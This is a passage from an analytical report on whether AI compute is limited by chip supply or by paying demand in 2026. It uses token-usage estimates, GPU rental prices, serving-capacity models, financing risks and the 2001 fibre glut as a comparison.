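| Compute | Output if only people can do task 2 | Value of one more unit of compute | Output if compute can do both | Value of one more unit of compute |
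|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5,050 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 500,050 | 0.5 |

If one human bottleneck remains, the value of extra compute falls to a tenth each time the stock of compute grows a hundredfold, but it never falls if that bottleneck is gone.

Wages, by contrast, are lower if compute can do the second task. With 10,000 units of compute, a worker adds 5 units of output if only people can do that task, but 0.5 if compute can do it too, because an employer would never pay more for a person than for the compute that does the same job. In the latter case, labour's share of income is 1 per cent, and it approaches zero as compute grows. Restrepo notes that total wages would still be at least as high as before AI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources.

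A constant value of compute is the strongest theoretical support for unbounded demand, because buyers would take any amount that cost less than this value. But the model doesn't include the cost of making chips. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so the model can't show whether the constant value exceeds the cost of another data centre. It also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much of every kind of work yields twice the output. (Restrepo discloses a seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

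The model describes the long run, but a forecast of the next ten years depends more on how the economy gets there. Restrepo describes two extremes. If compute is the constraint, AI can do the work before there are enough chips, and companies automate it gradually as chips become available. If algorithms are the constraint, compute is plentiful, and companies automate each kind of work as soon as AI can do it. Supply-side forecasters in effect assume the first case. In the second, the value of compute can fall while developers work on the next bottleneck, then rise sharply when they solve it.

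### A billion knowledge workers

Company usage gives a more concrete idea of how much compute AI could absorb at work. In early 2026, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Epoch AI assumes 25 input tokens for each output token, which works out to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. If a billion knowledge workers used AI at this rate, they would need 10^15 output tokens a day, or 11.6 billion a second.

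That is about twice the 6 billion tokens a second that the world's Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, so supply would catch up in about half a year. It would take almost a year and a half if all the use fell within the same eight hours of the day, because chips would then have to produce 35 billion tokens a second.

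Apple, too, is reported to give some staff up to $300 a day for AI. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys 25 million output tokens and the accompanying input at Kimi K2.6's price. If a billion workers each used that much a day, they would need 289 billion tokens a second, or 48 times the capacity at the end of 2025. Supply would reach that level in a little over three years.

The table adds three rates based on actual spending. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports that among Ramp's customers, the median company spends $136 a year per employee on AI, one at the 90th percentile about $7,300, and one at the 99th almost $90,000. The table converts these amounts to tokens at the price of Kimi K2.6. This overstates how many tokens the companies get, because most buy more expensive models.

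| Rate of use | Output tokens per worker per day | Tokens per second for a billion workers | Time for supply to catch up, from end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Ramp company | 31,000 | 0.4 billion | already enough |
| Meta | 1 million | 11.6 billion | half a year |
| 90th percentile Ramp company | 1.7 million | 19 billion | 1 year |
| 99th percentile Ramp company | 21 million | 240 billion | 3 years |
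| Apple's reported limit | 25 million | 289 billion | 3.2 years |

These times are rough because the capacity figure includes Blackwell chips that would be used for training, which makes supply look too large, and leaves out all other chips, which makes it look too small.

Neither Meta nor Apple is a good guide to what most companies would buy. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by the tokens they used. The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard* reports that some left agents running for hours just to raise their token counts. Meta has since told staff that it expects to set token budgets in 2027, according to The State of AI.

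The Apple figure is even weaker. Epoch AI attributes it to software engineers, but Wccftech's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don't Use Enough AI* (2026) describes it as an anecdote about teams that buy supplies. It is also a spending limit, and teams that spent far less risked being refused new staff, which gave them a strong incentive to waste tokens. If a billion people each spent $300 every working day, they would spend about $75 trillion a year, well over half of the world's economic output. Prices would have to fall far before ordinary workers could use AI at this rate.

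### How far can use per worker rise?

Once a billion workers use AI as heavily as Meta's employees did, more users can't add much demand. Use per worker, or the size of the models, would have to grow 3.4-fold a year to absorb the growth in supply. If models stay the same size, each worker would be using 454 times the Meta rate after five years, or 454 million output tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that a day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so each knowledge worker would be directing about 60 to 570 digital workers.

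A few people are already close to this. Meta's heaviest user used about 280 billion tokens in 30 days, or 360 million output tokens a day at the same ratio of input to output. The leaderboard makes it hard to know how much of that was useful.

The best evidence that people are using AI more intensively comes from inside OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. The research organisation got 3.1 days of work from agents for every day its staff worked.

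Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that these researchers' spending has recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate the median researcher would spend more than $1 million a day within a year, so the growth has to slow soon. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noticed that most of the rise came after late July, and guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, a better model caused the jump rather than a lower price.

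OpenAI's staff don't pay for their tokens, and the company doesn't limit how many they use. Their use therefore shows how much AI a researcher can find a use for, but not how much an employer would buy at full price. Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI as an example of what AI use may look like once the obstacles to adoption are gone, and they say it doesn't represent a typical organisation.

Employers who pay for AI tools have begun to limit spending on them. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reports that Uber allows each employee $1,500 a month per coding tool, after overrunning its AI budget. Huang and colleagues spoke to more than 50 companies and found that most had a cap, from $250 a month at an aerospace manufacturer to about $2,000 at the software firms Workday and Stripe. Some of the manufacturer's heaviest users spent their monthly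 allowance in four days.

These caps are hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the labour argument. An employer who was sure that each dollar of AI replaced ten dollars of wages would have no reason to limit spending on it. But managers usually can't tell which tokens replaced any work, so a cap may reflect poor measurement more than low value. Huang and colleagues also found that most employees at many companies never came near their limit. They see the low spending at typical companies as room for growth and expect AI companies' sales to keep rising, though their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells forecasts of AI spending to investors.

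### Brockman's claim

In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, from April 2026, Brockman said that there would not be enough compute in the world to meet demand for AI. He called one GPU for every person "a good baseline" and said that nobody was on course to build close to that many.

Two months later Brockman repeated the claim at a conference. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win* quotes his estimate that only 10 to 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT. He expected both the number of users and the depth of their use to grow enormously.

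The low number of agent users is a good reason to expect much more demand, but Brockman's claim that supply will never meet it is much stronger, and it is hard to test because he names no price. One GPU per person is also a huge amount of compute. If each GPU were equal to an H100, there would be 400 times as many as chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's rate of digital workers per H100-equivalent, every person on Earth would have 15 of them.

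OpenAI has a strong interest in people believing the claim, because a shortage of customers would hurt it far more than a shortage of chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $600 billion of future compute, which makes sense only if its revenue keeps roughly doubling each year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) adds that the company had missed several monthly sales targets that year. Willison notes in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but only about 50 million of them paid for a subscription. Brockman may still sincerely believe what he says, and OpenAI has put a great deal of money behind it.

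### Bottlenecks, slow adoption and smaller models

Compute is useful only together with other things. A drug company can have agents design thousands of new molecules, but it still has to test them on patients, and once it has more candidates than it can test, another thousand are worth very little. The toy economy with one human bottleneck has the same limit. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and hold back its research. Johnston and colleagues cite work by Demirer and co-authors in which large gains on individual tasks led to smaller gains in final output, because people still had to do the later steps.

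Erdil and Besiroglu take this objection seriously, along with regulation and people's preference for human-made goods, but think none of these rules out explosive growth. They object that critics rarely calculate how much growth a shortage of land or energy would still allow. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Even if they are right, bottlenecks could easily hold down the demand for compute for a decade.

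Slow adoption delays demand but does not set a limit on it. Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3 per cent of people with a company account for ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of those with a personal account. Huang and colleagues heard repeatedly from employees in finance who could use only the tools on Microsoft's platform.

The length of the delay strongly affects a forecast. Going from 20 million agent users to a billion would multiply demand by 50. If that takes three years, new users alone raise demand 3.7-fold a year, slightly faster than Epoch AI expects inference capacity to grow. If it takes ten years, they raise it only 1.5-fold a year, and compute per user would have to grow 2.3-fold a year for demand to keep pace with capacity.

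Customers may also decide that a smaller model is good enough. Huang and colleagues describe a travel company that changed its staff's default from Anthropic's Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, and the aerospace manufacturer switched Opus off. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, told the same conference as Brockman that companies will keep the most powerful models for managing and reviewing work and leave most of the work to cheaper ones. If a company moved nine tenths of its tokens to a model that needs a tenth of the compute per token, its compute use would fall by 81 per cent. It would then have to run more than five times as many tokens to need as many chips as before. Levie thinks companies will do at least that, because their demand for AI is growing faster than its efficiency.

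## Is supply or demand the binding constraint now, and what could change that?

In late 2026, buyers still wanted more AI chips than they could get. The best evidence is that renting old chips cost much more in October 2026 than a year earlier, even though Nvidia and others had delivered millions of faster ones. Estimates of token supply and demand are much less conclusive. How long the shortage lasts depends on how fast demand from paying customers grows and whether investors keep financing data centres before the revenue arrives.

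### How many tokens could the world's chips produce?

The most detailed public estimate of serving capacity is Epoch AI's, from May 2026. It assumes that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips run one model, Kimi K2.6. Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million of the faster GB300s by the end of 2025, and the estimate assumes they are all in racks of 72. Each request produces 1,000 tokens of output from 8,000, 25,000 or 128,000 tokens of input. The two larger input sizes represent agents, which have to read a lot of code or documents before writing.

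Arithmetic speed limits how fast a rack can process input. On a GB200 rack, the arithmetic for one user's 8,000 tokens takes about a millisecond, so a batch of 500 users takes half a second. The chips fetch the model's weights, about 500 gigabytes, from memory only once per batch, which takes less than a millisecond.

Memory limits how fast the rack can generate text, because the chips fetch the weights again for every token. A thousand fetches take 868 milliseconds, however many users share them. Each user adds about half a millisecond to that total, because the chips also fetch the results they stored while reading that user's text. With 500 users, the fetching takes 1.1 seconds, while the arithmetic takes only about a quarter of a second.

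Operators can overlap the two jobs, so that the chips do the arithmetic for one batch's input while they wait on memory for another batch's output. The time for a batch of B users, in milliseconds, is then whichever total is longer:

time = max(1.5·B, 869 + 0.5·B)

With 100 users, memory is the limit, and the rack generates 100,000 tokens in 0.92 seconds, or about 109,000 a second. With 869 users, memory and arithmetic both take 1.3 seconds, and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users would only make everyone wait longer. With 25,000 tokens of input, memory and arithmetic take equal time at 130 users, because part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the text's length.

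Most providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it fetches its weights less often. This multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2, but only while memory bandwidth is the limit.

Real racks are slower than this. On average, the uncorrected model overestimated the speed of the 111 benchmark runs fivefold. Epoch AI corrected it by using the arithmetic and memory speeds that chips reached in those runs and adding a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. For short requests, this lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack from just over 600,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The correction is smaller than fivefold because the model's errors were smaller for busier systems. But even the busiest systems in the benchmark were much smaller than a full rack, so the final figure is partly an extrapolation.

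Together, the racks could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for medium ones and 500 million for long ones. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year, the rate at which the chips' total arithmetic speed is growing. The chips' total memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year.

### Was that enough for the world's traffic?

The newsletter Exponential View puts the world's traffic at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Epoch AI compared this figure with its own estimate and concluded that the Blackwell chips could have handled all of the traffic if requests were short or medium-length.

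The comparison makes capacity look tighter than it was, because it compares output capacity with a total that probably includes input tokens. If the total does include input, output was only about 560 million tokens a second with short requests and 39 million with long ones.

Two adjustments work in the other direction, because many customers use larger models than Kimi K2.6 and developers also need chips for research. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that half of it is margin, so a GPT-5.5 token may cost about 3.75 times as much to produce. The table assumes that all traffic goes to models the size of GPT-5.5 and that only a third of the chips serve customers, which is roughly the upper limit of Anthropic's share.

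| Input per 1,000 tokens of output | Capacity running Kimi K2.6 (output tokens per second) | Capacity after both adjustments | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.8 billion | 0.56 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 0.53 billion | 0.19 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.044 billion | 0.039 billion |

The Blackwell chips could have handled about three times the world's traffic if requests were short, but would have been almost fully used if requests were long. The table leaves out all other chips, which provide about 60 per cent of the world's compute. It also leaves out the savings from caching text that agents send repeatedly and the extra capacity that operators need at busy times of day. Token counts are therefore consistent with anything from a large surplus to a shortage at peak hours.

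Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens programmers might want. About 47 per cent of the world's 30 million software engineers used AI daily in 2025. If they all used it as heavily as Meta's staff, they would need about 160 million output tokens a second. If they all spent up to Apple's reported limit, they would need about 4 billion. If their requests were long, that higher figure would be eight times what the Blackwell chips could produce, but few employers pay for that much use.

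The case for a coming shortage therefore depends on growth rates. Epoch AI puts the growth of token traffic at about tenfold a year, three times the growth of capacity. Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, reports a lower rate for Google in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026). Google processed 480 trillion tokens in May 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 6.7-fold rise. Over the last seven months of that period, growth slowed to an annual rate of 4.7-fold.

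### What do chip rents imply?

If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the price of compute should rise steeply. In the toy market with fixed capacity, the price is (A/S)^(1/e), so it would rise by a factor of (10/3.4)^(1/e) a year, or 2.9 at an elasticity of 1. The rent for an H100 is a good check on this because an H100 does the same amount of work on a given model every year.

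SemiAnalysis put the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025. A year later, customers were paying $2.74, according to an index of actual transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. The SemiAnalysis figure and the transaction index may cover different kinds of contract, so comparing them is rough, but it suggests that rents rose about 1.6-fold.

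| Elasticity e | Yearly price rise if demand grows 10× and supply 3.4× | Growth in demand implied by a 1.6× price rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.7× | 4.3× |
| 1 | 2.9× | 5.5× |
| 2 | 1.7× | 8.8× |

Rents therefore support the claim that demand was growing faster than supply. They are consistent with tenfold growth in demand only if the elasticity is above 2, but the estimates for individual models suggest that the market-wide elasticity is about 1 or lower. With an elasticity in that range, demand grew perhaps four- to sixfold, which is close to the growth in Google's traffic.

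Other prices were rising too. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent on 1 October, according to Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026). On Nvidia's earnings call in November, its finance chief and interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60 per cent since its launch, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese report of the call. Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that old chips keep their value, but the transaction index is consistent with this claim.

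Expensive memory could explain part of the increase. Matsuoka writes that contract prices for ordinary memory rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and that memory makes up 40 to 50 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components. When new chips become more expensive, owners of old ones can charge more, even if demand stays the same.

Matsuoka's cost model shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Power, staff and maintenance for an H100 cost about $0.32 an hour. Rents would fall close to that figure if many chips were idle, but customers were paying more than eight times as much.

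The H100's rent of $2.74 an hour was also well above the cost of doing the same work on new chips. Matsuoka assumes that a GB300 costs $55,000 in 2026, that the rest of the system adds half as much again, and that the owner writes it all off over four years. With power and staff, each GB300 costs about $2.75 an hour. It delivers about 2.6 times as much memory traffic as an H100, so the work of one H100 costs about $1.05 an hour on the new chip. An owner who rented out only 60 per cent of the hours would have to charge $1.75 to cover costs, and more to earn a return. Customers would have little reason to pay $2.74 for an H100 if they could get as many new chips as they wanted at cost.

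Buildings may now limit AI compute as much as chips do. Kress said that before shipping chips, Nvidia checks whether the customer has the land, the power and a building ready to run them in the quarter they arrive. In her example, a data centre that earned almost $50 billion a year would gain more than $10 billion by opening one quarter earlier. That gives owners a strong reason to open quickly, so the delays probably come from construction and power rather than weak demand.

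Anthropic cut quotas at peak hours and gave customers incentives to use its models at other times. The token estimates are consistent with a shortage at peak hours, since some of the same chips may be idle at night. Refused business is harder to measure because providers don't publish how many requests or contracts they turn down.

### Why token prices fell while chip rents rose

Kress also said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. Better software, the move to smaller models and the growing share of cached text explain how tokens could get cheaper while chips remained scarce.

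Operators can still serve much more traffic with their existing chips. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a change in how Microsoft serves AI models. Short and long requests usually share the same machines, so a long request can hold up dozens of short ones and fill the memory they need. Microsoft sorted requests by input length and sent each group to its own machines. During a peak hour in one region, the machines for short requests handled batches 14 times as large as those for long ones, and the company needed about half as many chips for the same traffic.

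If every provider could do this, serving capacity would double without new chips, a gain equal to about seven months of growth at Epoch AI's rate. The result comes from one hour at one company, and some rivals may already sort their requests. Still, gains like this can end a shortage as effectively as a new factory, and a forecaster who counts only chips will miss them.

### Do token counts overstate paying demand?

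Matsuoka argues that the growth in tokens exaggerates the growth in what people will pay for, and gives five reasons.

Providers create some of the traffic themselves. Google adds AI summaries to search results whether or not users ask for them, so its token count partly reflects its own product decisions.

Some of OpenRouter's traffic growth comes from developers switching from other services, such as OpenAI's own, and this switching doesn't increase total AI traffic.

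Subsidies also inflate the count, especially in China's price war, where companies sell tokens below cost. Some customers would leave if they had to pay full price.

Agents also use many tokens of little value. Matsuoka estimates that they use about 15 times as many tokens per request as people do, largely because they repeatedly reread the same text. Companies that want to save money will cut these tokens first.

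Finally, published growth rates come from an unusually good period and unusually successful companies. Agents overtook people on OpenRouter only in February 2026, so growth measured that summer reflects the period of fastest growth. Companies also tend to publish token counts when they are impressive.

After allowing for these five effects, Matsuoka thinks underlying demand was growing two- to threefold a year in mid-2026, not four- to sevenfold. This is a judgement, since the effects have no individual estimates. Some of them also matter less for chips than for revenue. An unrequested summary still needs compute, and Google will keep paying for it as long as it helps the search business. Cached text, by contrast, inflates token counts but needs little compute.

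Matsuoka's more radical claim is that in the second quarter of 2026 companies stopped giving agents as much text as possible, as they had in 2025, and began setting budgets, trimming inputs and sending easy tasks to cheaper models. Matsuoka cites a survey in which about 60 per cent of firms said they were holding back AI spending. If companies did change, growth rates measured before then are a poor guide to future growth. But Matsuoka also accepts that using fewer tokens per task is a gain in efficiency and that the number of tasks can still grow, and asks for two quarters of new data before drawing a conclusion.

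The data since then show no slowdown in token use. Kress cited OpenRouter figures showing that weekly traffic had grown 35-fold in a year and 3.5-fold in the latest three months. The trend in spending is less clear. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that spending rose by only 8 per cent in November, after 40 per cent in October. Matsuoka regards growing token use with stalled spending as the sign of a crash. But one month is too short to show that spending has stalled, and growth of 8 per cent a month would still multiply it 2.5-fold in a year.

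Cloud revenue is a broader measure of demand in dollars. Google's cloud sales rose by 103 per cent in the year to the third quarter (Haranas 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*), and Microsoft's Azure sales rose by 48 per cent (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). These figures include ordinary cloud services, so AI revenue probably grew faster. They also include spending by AI developers that pay with investors' money, so they are an imperfect measure of what end users will pay.

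### How fast must demand grow to pay for the buildout?

Matsuoka also calculates how fast token use must grow to keep the planned data centres busy. Let K be the growth in capacity over three years and s the share by which the memory traffic per token falls each year. If owners need to use 90 per cent of their capacity at the end, token use has to grow each year by a factor of

g = (0.9·K)^(1/3) / (1 − s)

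Matsuoka assumes capacity will grow by 45 per cent in 2027, 40 per cent in 2028 and 30 per cent in 2029, or 2.6-fold in total. With efficiency gains of 30 per cent a year, g is 1.9, so token use must roughly double every year, and Matsuoka expects it would have to do so for four years in a row. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, owners would be using less than half their capacity by 2029.

How much token use must grow to fill data centres depends on how quickly efficiency improves. One of the main ways to save memory is to compress the results that a model stores while it reads, and Matsuoka notes that the best methods are already close to the theoretical limit. Token use has to grow only 1.6-fold if efficiency gains slow to 15 per cent a year, but 2.4-fold if they speed up to 45 per cent. Better efficiency makes it harder for owners to fill their data centres, unless cheaper tokens attract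 enough extra use.

The assumption about capacity matters even more. Growth of 45 per cent in 2027 is far below the supply-side forecasts. The table applies Matsuoka's formula to the 2.25-fold annual growth in the AI 2027 forecast and to the 3.4-fold growth that Epoch AI expects in serving capacity.

| Growth in capacity | Required yearly growth in tokens if efficiency improves 15% a year | 30% a year | 45% a year |
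|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuoka: 2.6× in three years | 1.6× | 1.9× | 2.4× |
| AI 2027: 2.25× a year | 2.6× | 3.1× | 3.9× |
| Epoch AI: 3.4× a year | 3.9× | 4.7× | 6.0× |

If demand grows two- to threefold a year, as Matsuoka thinks, it will fill the data centres in the first row at the central rate of efficiency, but not those in the other two rows. A forecaster who expects supply to keep growing 3.4-fold a year also has to expect token use to grow almost fivefold a year. Google's traffic was growing at about that rate in early 2026, but that growth would have to continue for three years, multiplying traffic about 100-fold.

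Full data centres can still lose money if tokens become too cheap, so Matsuoka's scenarios also depend on whether customers keep paying much more for the best models.

| Scenario | Odds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlord oligopoly | 25% | Demand grows just fast enough, and firms with older, paid-off chips set prices |
| Commoditization crash | 25% | Token use grows less than 1.7× a year, or the prices of the best models collapse |
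| Jevons absorption | 20% | Token use grows at least 2.5× a year and fills every data centre |
| System-layer re-differentiation | 18% | The best models stay expensive, and most profit goes to firms that direct work between models |
| Geopolitical bifurcation | 12% | Export controls divide the market between Western and Chinese models |

These odds are judgements rather than results of the model. Across five drafts, Matsuoka raised the odds of a crash from 15 to 30 per cent, then lowered them to 25 after reviewers objected that the evidence of a change covered only a few weeks. Matsuoka built the model with Anthropic's Claude and credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with contributing to the critique of token counts. The scenarios are most useful for showing how small a difference in growth could separate a crash from a boom. Growth of 1.7-fold a year could mean a crash and 2.5-fold a boom, while plausible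 estimates of current growth range from twofold to sevenfold.

### What if investors stop paying?

Demand for chips comes partly from customers and partly from investors who expect more customers later. Most of Anthropic's spending on compute goes to research and development, which its current customers don't directly ask for. If investors withdrew, some chip orders would disappear even though the factories in a supply-side forecast would still exist.

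Suppose that the world has 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, after adding 32 million during the year. A forecast that the total will grow 2.25-fold a year puts it at 263 million at the end of 2028. Nervous investors could make the total much lower without any change in the supply of wafers, memory or lithography machines. If they hold purchases at 32 million a year, it will reach only 116 million. If they cut purchases by half, to 16 million a year, it will reach 84 million, less than a third of the forecast.

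AI investment has become hard to finance from profits alone. St. Amant and colleagues cite a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will together invest more than $700 billion in 2026, about three quarters of it in AI. They warn that investors may have reached the limit of the risk they can take, and that capital could become more expensive or run short if the industry can't earn more from each dollar of hardware. The warning is notable because they work at Microsoft, one of the companies with the most cash. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that some of Microsoft's rivals are having to rely more on capital markets.

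Suppliers have also taken on some of the risk. Nvidia's purchase commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, mostly because it promised to buy memory for several years. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. They include a guarantee of up to $105 billion for an Ohio site that will supply OpenAI with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity under 20-year leases. The guarantee takes effect one building at a time, starting around 2028, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

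These arrangements are roughly what Dwarkesh Patel and Dean proposed, in which buyers give suppliers enough security to expand. They make the supply forecast more reliable as long as the buyers can pay, but they spread the losses to more companies if the buyers can't. In Matsuoka's scenario, if OpenAI earned less than it expected, it might not be able to pay Oracle, which has borrowed to build data centres for it. Oracle would then order fewer chips from Nvidia, and memory makers would finish their new factories just as orders fell.

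Some of the sums in this chain are firmer than others. Oracle's backlog of about $523 billion comes from an audited filing, while the $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate programme is an announced ambition. Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI was only a letter of intent and stalled in early 2026. Many press reports add all of these together, which overstates how much anyone has promised to pay.

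Whether owners lose money depends on when they bought. Matsuoka calculates the share of tokens an owner must sell at premium prices to break even, and thinks 10 to 20 per cent is realistic. If premium prices hold, owners who bought in 2026, when memory was very expensive, need 31 per cent. If cheap models pull down premium prices and memory stays expensive, owners who buy in 2028 or 2029 need 21 to 38 per cent. Only those who buy in 2027 can break even with a realistic share in every case, at 8 to 11 per cent. A lender who accepts these figures would be most cautious about data centres due in 2028 and 2029, the same years in which long-range supply forecasts depend on new financing.

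### The fall in AI shares

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Next Web reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres.

Lower share prices make new capital more expensive. If a company's shares fall by 25 per cent, it has to sell a third more of them to raise the same amount. Lenders also become more careful when borrowers are worth less.

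So far, chip purchases have not fallen with share prices. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in late October, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. In mid-November it also raised its forecast of revenue growth from 70 to 75 per cent for the fiscal year ending in January 2028 (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). However, buyers had placed many of these orders before shares fell, so a shortage of capital would affect decisions about new sites before it affected Nvidia's sales. The new forecast is still below the latest quarter's revenue growth of 103 per cent.

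### The fibre glut of 2001

Telecoms companies went through a similar boom in the late 1990s, when they laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable across the United States. Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs checked the claim in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) and found that traffic had grown at about that rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996, but had since slowed to roughly doubling every year.

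Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows 12.6-fold a year. A company that planned for that rate would expect almost 2,000 times the original traffic after three years, but the actual increase was eightfold. Engineers also found ways to send many colours of light through one fibre, so each cable could carry far more data. Much of the new fibre stayed unused, and prices for capacity collapsed. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July after an accounting scandal.

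Internet demand grew very fast throughout this period, and traffic eventually required much of the capacity. The builders failed because their debts came due before that traffic arrived. AI shares some of these conditions, including growth rates taken from a short and exceptional period, suppliers who repeat those rates, and technical progress that lets existing equipment handle more work.

Telecoms companies had fibre that nobody was using, whereas in late 2026 owners of four-year-old AI chips could rent them out at higher prices than a year earlier. But high prices now don't rule out a glut later, since fibre prices also looked healthy before the new cables opened. A glut of chips would also end differently from the fibre glut. Fibre lasts for decades, so later owners bought it cheaply and used it, but newer chips would make most idle ones obsolete within a few years.

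### Signs that demand has become the limit

A fall in H100 rents would not by itself show that demand had become the limit. Matsuoka expects Nvidia's Rubin chips to do the same work for about $0.60 an hour in 2027, so H100 rents should fall far below $2.74 as Rubin becomes widely available, even if every chip is busy. Rents below the cost of new capacity would suggest that demand had become the limit, because nobody would then build more for profit. If rents approached the running cost of about $0.32, many chips would probably be idle already.

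Forecasters can learn more by looking at rents and chip purchases together.

| | Rents are rising | Rents are falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip purchases are rising** | Demand is growing faster than supply | Supply is catching up, or new chips are much cheaper to use |
| **Chip purchases are falling** | Builders lack chips, power or financing | Demand is weakening |

In late 2026 the market was in the top left box. Microsoft's results show why both measures are necessary. Bishop reports that the company invested $45.2 billion in the third quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion. Late deliveries, unfinished buildings or doubts about demand could each have caused the shortfall. Delays are the more likely explanation because rents were still high. If rents had been falling, the same shortfall would have been a bad sign for demand.

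Weekly prices are too noisy for this purpose. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows the implied rental prices of two closely related Nvidia chips moving in opposite directions in the last week of November. Contract renewals are more informative because both sides commit for a year or more. If customers who paid high rents in 2026 renew at prices below the cost of new capacity, or don't renew, they have found that they need less compute than they expected.

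Matsuoka would call a crash if token use grew less than about 1.7-fold a year for two quarters in a row while developers began cutting the prices of their best models. Neither had happened by November. Token use was growing many times faster than that, and OpenAI's July price cuts excluded its most powerful model.

Decisions about data centres for 2028 and 2029 should give the earliest warning of a change, because companies have to commit money to a data centre years before its chips arrive. Matsuoka suggests watching whether owners go ahead with these projects, shrink them or lease existing capacity instead. Cancellations would lower the supply forecast for those years even while chips remained scarce and rents high.

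## How have demand forecasts been made, and how have they fared?

Companies deciding whether to build data centres for 2028 and 2029 can consult a few demand forecasts. Some forecasters multiply the number of AI users by how much each one uses. Others estimate what firms will spend, or add AI to a model of the whole economy. It is too early to fully judge any of these forecasts, but the events of 2026 already test several of their assumptions.

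### BCG's forecast for 2028

*GenAI's Impact on Computing Power* (Azhar, Candelon and colleagues, 2024), a study by BCG's research arm and Exponential View, examined whether generative AI would cause a lasting shortage of compute. It used high figures for demand and moderate ones for supply, so that a shortage would look unlikely if supply still proved sufficient.

They assumed that 30 per cent of the world's large businesses, and 20 per cent of smaller businesses and government bodies, would use generative AI substantially by 2028. Each employee of these organisations would have one agent, using 500,000 tokens a day in 2025 and 2 million in 2028. They took this growth rate of 60 per cent a year from mobile data traffic between 2012 and 2022.

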